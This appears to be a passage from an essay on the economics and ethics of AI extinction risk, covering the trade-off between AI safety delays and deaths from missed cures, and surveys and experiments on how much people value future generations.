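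Ord also objected that a package which only just passes on average must contain parts that fail, so a government would fund less than the whole. Thornley answered that the main calculation used deliberately harsh assumptions and that each part might well pass on more reasonable ones. He then wrote a paragraph for the chapter using less cautious figures. He answered the complaint that cost-benefit analysts distrust such speculative numbers by saying that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is a fair defence of using a guess, but it doesn't show that this one is unbiased.

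Ord and Thornley disagreed more sharply about democracy. Ord thought a government could act for future generations before most voters ask it to without being undemocratic. He argued that people admire leaders who saw a moral truth early, as some did over slavery. He preferred the term "democratically infeasible" to "unacceptable", because the obstacle is that voters would reject very costly policies. Thornley kept "unacceptable" because he thinks it would also be wrong for a government to go far beyond what citizens are willing to pay. He conceded that this applies only to policies with large total costs, not to every small rule that fails a cost-benefit test.

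Ord's other main objection was that longtermism needn't demand too much. Someone can believe that all people matter equally, whenever they live, and still believe in limits on the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. Other people object to extinction because it would break a partnership across 10,000 generations, and they can do so without multiplying by the number of future lives. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on protecting its future. The selfish people in Jones's main case would spend almost 16% of theirs on AI risk alone.

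Thornley replied that their target was the argument that relies on multiplying the value of a life by an enormous future population. He accepted that other longtermist arguments avoid its extreme conclusions, but said that a government can't use them to decide where to stop. An official with a billion dollars needs to know how large a reduction in risk would justify spending it. Cost-benefit analysis that includes altruistic willingness to pay could provide an answer, but nobody has yet measured that willingness well enough to use it.

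### When safety costs lives

All of these calculations concern safety measures that cost money. Jones assumes in the spending paper that society will develop AI, and Shulman and Thornley's package contains nothing that would delay it for long. If AI would bring better medical treatments, a delay would also mean that some living people die waiting for them. Shulman and Thornley briefly mention missed cures as one of the burdens that very cautious regulation might place on people alive today.

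The size of that burden can be estimated from their projection that 6.45% of living Americans will die of other causes over the decade, or about 2.1 million a year. If AI would prevent half of these deaths, and waiting one year would postpone this benefit by one year, the delay would lead to about 1.06 million more American deaths. At $7 million per life, that is a loss of $7.4 trillion, more than 18 times the cost of the whole safety package.

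Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 3.3 million living Americans in expectation. A year's delay is worthwhile for them only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.32 percentage points. The table compares this threshold with the one set by a rule that also counts 12.5 later people for each living person, the ratio of 100 billion to 8 billion. The comparison leaves out discounting and assumes that later people get the treatments either way.

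| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Risk reduction needed, counting the living | Counting later people too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.32 points | 0.024 points |
| 10% | 0.064 points | 0.005 points |
| 1% | 0.006 points | 0.0005 points |

In the first row, if a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.1 points, living people should reject it, while a planner who counts everyone should accept it. A modest amount of altruism toward later generations would not change living people's decision. The added safety is worth $2.3 trillion to living Americans, which is $5.1 trillion less than the year's delay would cost. To make up the difference, they would each have to be willing to pay about $15,600 for the sake of later generations.

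The same selfish person can thus support heavy spending on safety and oppose delaying AI. In July 2025 slides on the spending paper, Jones presents his two results together. People who should spend a large share of GDP to reduce a small risk from AI would also accept the 25% extinction risk mentioned earlier if AI halved mortality. They care only about their total risk of dying, which safety spending lowers but delaying AI can raise.

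The harm from a delay depends on whom the treatments would save and for how long. The table counts every death equally, but most people who die in a given year are old. If a treatment gave them only a quarter of the years that a typical victim of extinction would lose, the 0.32 points would fall to 0.08, and living people should accept the delay. If AI cured ageing, each person who died during the wait would lose far more years, which is how Bostrom arrives at cutoffs as high as 97%.

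Self-interest can also favour a delay when the danger is large. If the risk from AI falls by a tenth every year, waiting a year cuts a 50% risk by 5 percentage points, but cuts the 1% risk in Jones's main case by only 0.1 points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, and each death counts equally, living people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 3.2%. A planner who also counts later people should wait until it is about 0.24%.

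## Surveys and experiments on what living people want for later generations

Most people say that human extinction would be bad, though perhaps fewer than one would expect. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, and 78% said it would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also allowed a middle answer in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In their two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% called extinction within the next century bad, 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good.

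These answers don't show how much anyone cares about people not yet born, because a completely selfish person also has reason to call extinction bad. Coleman and colleagues also asked Americans for their reasons. The reasons rated highest were that extinction would destroy all human progress, that it would fail a duty to protect future generations, and that it would cause pain to the people dying. So people do consider later generations, but the ratings don't show how much of their own welfare they would give up for them.

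The middle answer is hard to interpret. About a quarter of participants called the catastrophe neither good nor bad, though most participants imagined it killing everyone and causing a great deal of suffering. Those who gave this answer may have pictured it happening after their own deaths, or may not have thought about it for long.

### Comparing the death of 80% with the death of everyone

Parfit's comparison is a better test because it separates the deaths from the loss of the future. Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 British adults to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. People who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, that between the first two or that between the last two. Parfit had used 99%, but the psychologists chose 80% to make recovery more plausible.

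Each person saw one of five versions:

- the basic version
- a version about zebras instead of people
- a version in which the catastrophe makes 80% or 100% of people sterile and kills nobody
- the basic version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, which explained that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived
- a version in which humanity, if it survives, recovers and has a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

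Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 855 Americans. They also gave the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share of those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order who thought the second difference was greater.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
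| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them. We can also estimate from the basic answers how much weight people give later generations. Suppose that losing all of them counts *w* times as much as losing everyone alive now, and that humanity recovers fully if 20% survive. The first difference is then 0.8 and the second is 0.2 + *w*, so the second is greater only if *w* is above 0.6.

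In the earlier altruism model with *β* = 0.8, *w* was 4 and the acceptable risk was 4.8%. If we take the basic answers at face value, 77% of these British respondents have a *w* below 0.6, which would put their acceptable risk in that example between 13.5% and 20%.

The basic version doesn't mention recovery, however. Someone with a *w* of 4 who saw a 45% chance that the survivors would eventally die out would put the first difference at 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 and the second at 0.2 + 2.2 = 2.4. They would therefore give the same answer as someone who doesn't care about later generations at all, despite caring a great deal about them.

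The sterility version is the closest any of these studies comes to the Last Generation policy. Critics of Bostrom's paper expected politicians to call universal infertility catastrophic, and the public seems to agree that it is the worst of the three outcomes. 83% of British and 92% of American participants gave the expected ranking. But most of those people thought the step from no sterility to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to 100%, even though only the second step ends humanity. They may have been thinking of the people who wanted children and couldn't have them. In the American sample, the difference from the basic version was also not statistically significant.

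Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences, and suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it carefully. In both national samples, people who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This gives their view some support, but the reminder could also have worked by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted, since it drew attention to humanity's future without adding anything about the people who would die.

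The 77% is weaker evidence of what people want in an actual decision about AI, because that version guarantees recovery and a future far better than today. The Americans in the first study expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The result does show that people's judgements depend on how good they think later lives will be. In the first study, too, people who expected a better future thought extinction was worse.

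### Whether adding happy people is good

Someone could dislike extinction because it would end science or culture, without thinking that more happy lives make the world better. Schubert and colleagues asked their first American sample whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above neutral. People who agreed more strongly were somewhat more likely to call extinction bad, with a correlation of 0.22.

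*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People thought it good, rather than morally neutral, to create happy people, and bad to create unhappy ones. So most people don't seem to share Narveson's neutrality, though this doesn't refute him, since he was arguing about what morality requires.

If most people think this, then *k*, the welfare at which they don't mind whether a later generation exists, is probably below the level of a happy life. But it would be difficult to get a number for *k*, or for a government's critical level, from their other answers. Caviola and colleagues also report that participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and populations with higher average welfare. Some judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. No rule with a critical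 level of zero or higher allows that, because such a rule counts every suffering person as a loss. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total.

People can also think a happy life is good without being willing to make a sacrifice for it. For example, someone can sincerely believe that another billion happy people would improve the world and still be unwilling to wait a year for a new medicine so that those people can be born.

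### Lives saved now and lives saved later

Economists have tried to measure how much weight people give to those who live later by asking about trade-offs. Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991 for *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). In a typical question, the government could afford only one of two pollution programmes, which cost the same. One would save 100 lives now, and the other 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question made the option the person had rejected more attractive.

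The median respondent thought that saving one life today was equivalent to saving 2.3 lives in 5 years, 6 lives in 25 years or about 45 lives in 100 years. 47% chose a programme that would save 100 lives today over one that would save 7,000 lives in a century. But about 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people, and some of them mentioned a responsibility to future generations.

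A ratio of 45 over a century corresponds to a discount rate of just under 4% a year. If the rate is constant and generations are 30 years apart, *β* is about 0.32 and all later generations together count roughly half as much as the living. The acceptable risk in the earlier example would then be about 14.5%, similar to what the basic version of Parfit's comparison implied.

The people who always chose to save lives today gave reasons that make this figure doubtful. In the Washington survey, 31% of them said technological progress would provide other ways to save people later, and 15% said the future is uncertain. People who gave these reasons may value later lives as much as present ones but doubt that the programme would be needed or would work. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which sounds more like a real preference for the present.

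Parents with children under 18 had higher discount rates than other people when the later programme was at least 25 years away. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Barro's model. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are young, which is concern for people already alive.

Their surveys also asked about age. The median respondent thought that saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving seven or eight 60-year-olds, a larger gap than their remaining years of life would justify, and older respondents didn't disagree. Most people who would die during a delay in AI are old. If each of those deaths counted a seventh as much as the death of a typical victim of extinction, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay would fall from the 0.32 percentage points calculated earlier to about 0.05.

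A more basic problem is that the same method could support almost any weight on later generations, depending on how the question is worded. In *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, Frederick (2003) gave 401 people different versions of the question and got widely varying results, partly because some versions made people think about uncertainty and others didn't. Answers to many versions showed no preference for current generations over future ones. If people do give every generation equal weight, *β* is 1 and the acceptable risk falls to the figure from counting everyone equally.

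Even a perfect version of the study would be little help in measuring what people think about extinction, because the people whom pollution would kill in 100 years will exist whichever programme the government chooses, whereas extinction would prevent later generations from existing.

### What people say they would give up for safety

These surveys contain little direct evidence of what people would pay to prevent extinction. Coleman and colleagues came closest when they asked how much of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risks. The median American answer was 11%, and the median estimate of current spending was 2%. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, 11% is $4,400, or 880 times the $5 that Shulman and Thornley used as an illustration for refuges. But respondents said what the world should spend, and none of them had to pay. Their answers also covered everything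 they fear about extinction, including their own deaths.

Other answers from the same people suggest that their support was weaker than this. Of the 185 participants, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve that priority, they gave a median answer of 30%. Their median estimate of the actual risk was 5%, and 71% gave a threshold above their own estimate. At least a third of the sample must therefore have said both that reducing extinction risk should be the highest priority and that extinction wasn't likely enough to justify this. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

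Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before it deserved the highest priority. This question made it more obvious that extinction would kill more people, and their median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. The question had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between extinction risk and other issues.

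The new median threshold of 9.5% was still far too high for someone who cared in proportion to the number of deaths. Such a person might give the city priority only if its destruction were certain. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, so a 1 in 8,000 (0.0125%) risk of it should be enough for them to make it a priority. The median is 760 times higher than that, even though this calculation leaves out everyone not yet born.

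In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues taught people for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most participants learned the method, but their thresholds and priorities stayed the same. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction fell from 12% to 5%, so more of them concluded that extinction wasn't likely enough to take priority. People may have firm views about priorities that don't come from such calculations. If so, giving them better numbers won't reveal a hidden willingness to pay.

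American voters show a similar pattern for AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. The title overstates this a little, since someone can care about extinction and still vote on the price of food. But a low estimate of the risk can't explain the priorities of the voters who called extinction likely.

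Australians sounded much more cautious when a survey offered them specific trade-offs. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the 933 people surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33% for the extra 20 years alone. The survey result partly supports Haggstrom's prediction that most people would refuse even a 1% risk for a much longer life.

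In the same survey, 80% of respondents also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. They could easily support this out of self-interest. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the earlier calculation for the United States implies that a ten-year delay is about as bad for living people as a 3.2-percentage-point increase in risk, which is smaller than the 4.5-point reduction they would get from the delay.

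A majority also supported delays of 50 years. For the same gain in safety, living people would lose about 16 points from such a delay if AI would prevent half of all deaths, so selfish people should refuse it. But if they expect AI to prevent only a tenth of deaths, the loss is again about 3.2 points and selfish people should agree. We can't treat respondents' support for a long delay as concern for later generations without knowing what they expected from AI.

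Distrust is another possible explanation. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe, and 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. Such people may refuse a 1% risk because they don't think anyone should sell a product that dangerous, or because they don't believe the promised benefits. The questions were also about catastrophe in general, which needn't mean extinction. The answers are still useful evidence of which policies people would support, though they don't show why.

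### Groups that decide for their successors

In laboratory experiments, people can make sacrifices for those who come after them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the Future*, gave groups of five a shared pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the members took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, later groups got nothing.

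Most members took no more than their fair share of 10, but a minority took more, and this was usually enough to exhaust the pool quickly. If four people take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, for example, the total is 60 instead of 50. The pool lasted when the members voted and everyone had to take the median amount, but voting didn't protect it when the result bound only some of them.

The experiment shows that a group can greatly harm its successors even if most of its members don't want to. The same could happen with AI if a single developer can endanger everyone. It would then be a mistake to infer from a society's behaviour that its members don't care about the future, and surveys would be better evidence of what they want.

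Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017), in *Negotiating with the Future*, tested whether groups choose differently when someone represents later generations. Small groups chose between a larger payment for themselves, which reduced what later groups could earn, and a smaller payment that left later groups no worse off. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for the later groups. Of the groups with such a member, 60% chose the smaller payment, compared with 28% of the groups without one.

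That is a large effect for such a simple change, and it offers some hope for proposals to appoint guardians for future generations. But it does not show how much the other members cared about the future. They may have already cared about their successors and needed a reminder, or they may have found it awkward to refuse someone sitting in front of them.

In both experiments, the successors exist whatever the first group does, and they receive less money if that group is greedy. The results are therefore more relevant to debt and pollution than to extinction. An experiment can't easily test whether people want successors to exist at all, because researchers can't make the existence of future people depend on how participants divide a few dollars.

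### What extinction would do to the lives of the living

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that concern for later generations is harder to separate from people's own interests than it has seemed so far. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile and the people now alive will be the last.

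The reader wouldn't die early in either case, and in the second case nobody would. Scheffler still expects that many activities would come to seem much less worthwhile. Someone looking for a cure for cancer would have few or no future patients to help. Artists and scholars often see their work as part of a tradition that others will continue. He suspects that even ordinary pleasures might suffer. Since we carry on confidently despite knowing that we will die, he concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers after our deaths matters more to us than our own survival.

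If he is right, the Last Generation policy is bad for living people even if their preferences are self-regarding. Each of them had a remaining life worth 50 under either policy. Suppose knowing that humanity was ending made those lives a tenth less valuable. The total for 8 billion people would be 360 billion under Last Generation and 400 billion under Continue, and Last Generation would be better for them only if the machines added more than 5 to the value of each person's life. Society would then have a reason to choose Continue even if it gave no separate weight to people not yet born.

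Harry Frankfurt, who comments on the argument in the same book, thinks much would keep its value. We could still enjoy music and friendship, and relieving pain would still be worthwhile. Susan Wolf suggests that people might respond to the news by caring for one another instead of despairing. Humanity will presumably die out one day anyway, but hardly anyone sees that as a reason to give up medical research. Scheffler himself discusses this puzzle, using the example of the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding.

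We can't observe how people would react to knowing that humanity will die out, and they may be poor at predicting their own reactions. American voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't seem to have given up their careers in large numbers, but they may not believe it as Scheffler's readers are supposed to, or they may expect extinction to be far off.

His argument also matters less if an AI system kills everyone suddenly, because nobody would live with the knowledge that humanity was ending. Some loss could remain if the value of what people have already done depends on what happens later. For example, a researcher's ten years of work on a cancer drug might have been pointless if everyone died before it was ready, even if the researcher never knew.

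The size of the loss would still depend on how many people are alive now. The cancer researcher needs enough future patients to make her work worthwhile, but she would care little whether humanity lasted another thousand years or another billion. A society persuaded by Scheffler's argument could therefore be more cautious about ending humanity soon and still accept much more risk than a longtermist would.

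### Which answers could enter a sum of preferences

A planner adding up people's preferences should leave out their predictions. If a respondent chooses to save lives today because they expect medicine to improve, the planner shouldn't conclude that they give later people little weight. The planner can instead use the best available forecasts of medicine and count only what the respondent wants given those forecasts. The planner therefore can't use the median discount rates of Cropper and colleagues as they stand, or the thresholds from Coleman and colleagues, which depend on what else people think governments should be doing.

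Framing effects are a less serious objection if one version of a question gives people relevant facts that another leaves out. For the comparison of 80% and 100% deaths, the answers after the long-term reminder seem better than the basic ones, because those respondents at least knew that survivors might recover. A fairer version would describe the victims' suffering just as fully. On the existing evidence, roughly 40% to 50% of people who rank the outcomes in the expected order find extinction uniquely bad once they consider the future, though the true share could be considerably higher or lower.

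This question shows only how respondents rank the outcomes, though, and the sum requires a measure of how strongly they prefer one to another. Someone with a *w* of 0.7 and someone with a *w* of 1,000 would give the same answer. To measure the wish for later people to exist, a survey would have to ask what respondents would give up to prevent a painless end to births that left everyone now alive unaffected. It could then vary the number of future people to see whether the answers changed. If they didn't, they could still be used, because a person may want humanity to continue without caring how large it becomes, but the sum would then give a trillion future lives no more weight than a billion.

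Hypothetical answers probably overstate what people would pay, since respondents can sound generous without paying anything. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about taxes or delays that people would actually face, as the Australian survey did to some extent. Those answers could reasonably count as votes on a policy, even though they mix self-interest, distrust and concern for descendants.

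A vote can give a very different result from a sum of preferences. Suppose that 77% of people have a *w* of 0.3 and the other 23% have a *w* of 10. In the earlier example with a possible gain of 25%, the first group would accept an extinction risk of up to 16% and the second only 2.2%. The average *w* is about 2.5, mostly because of the 23% who care strongly, so the sum of everyone's preferences gives an acceptable risk of 6.6%. If these people held a referendum on an AI project with a 10% risk of extinction, 77% would vote for it, although the sum of their preferences would be against it. Surveys have so far measured very badly how strongly the most concerned people care.
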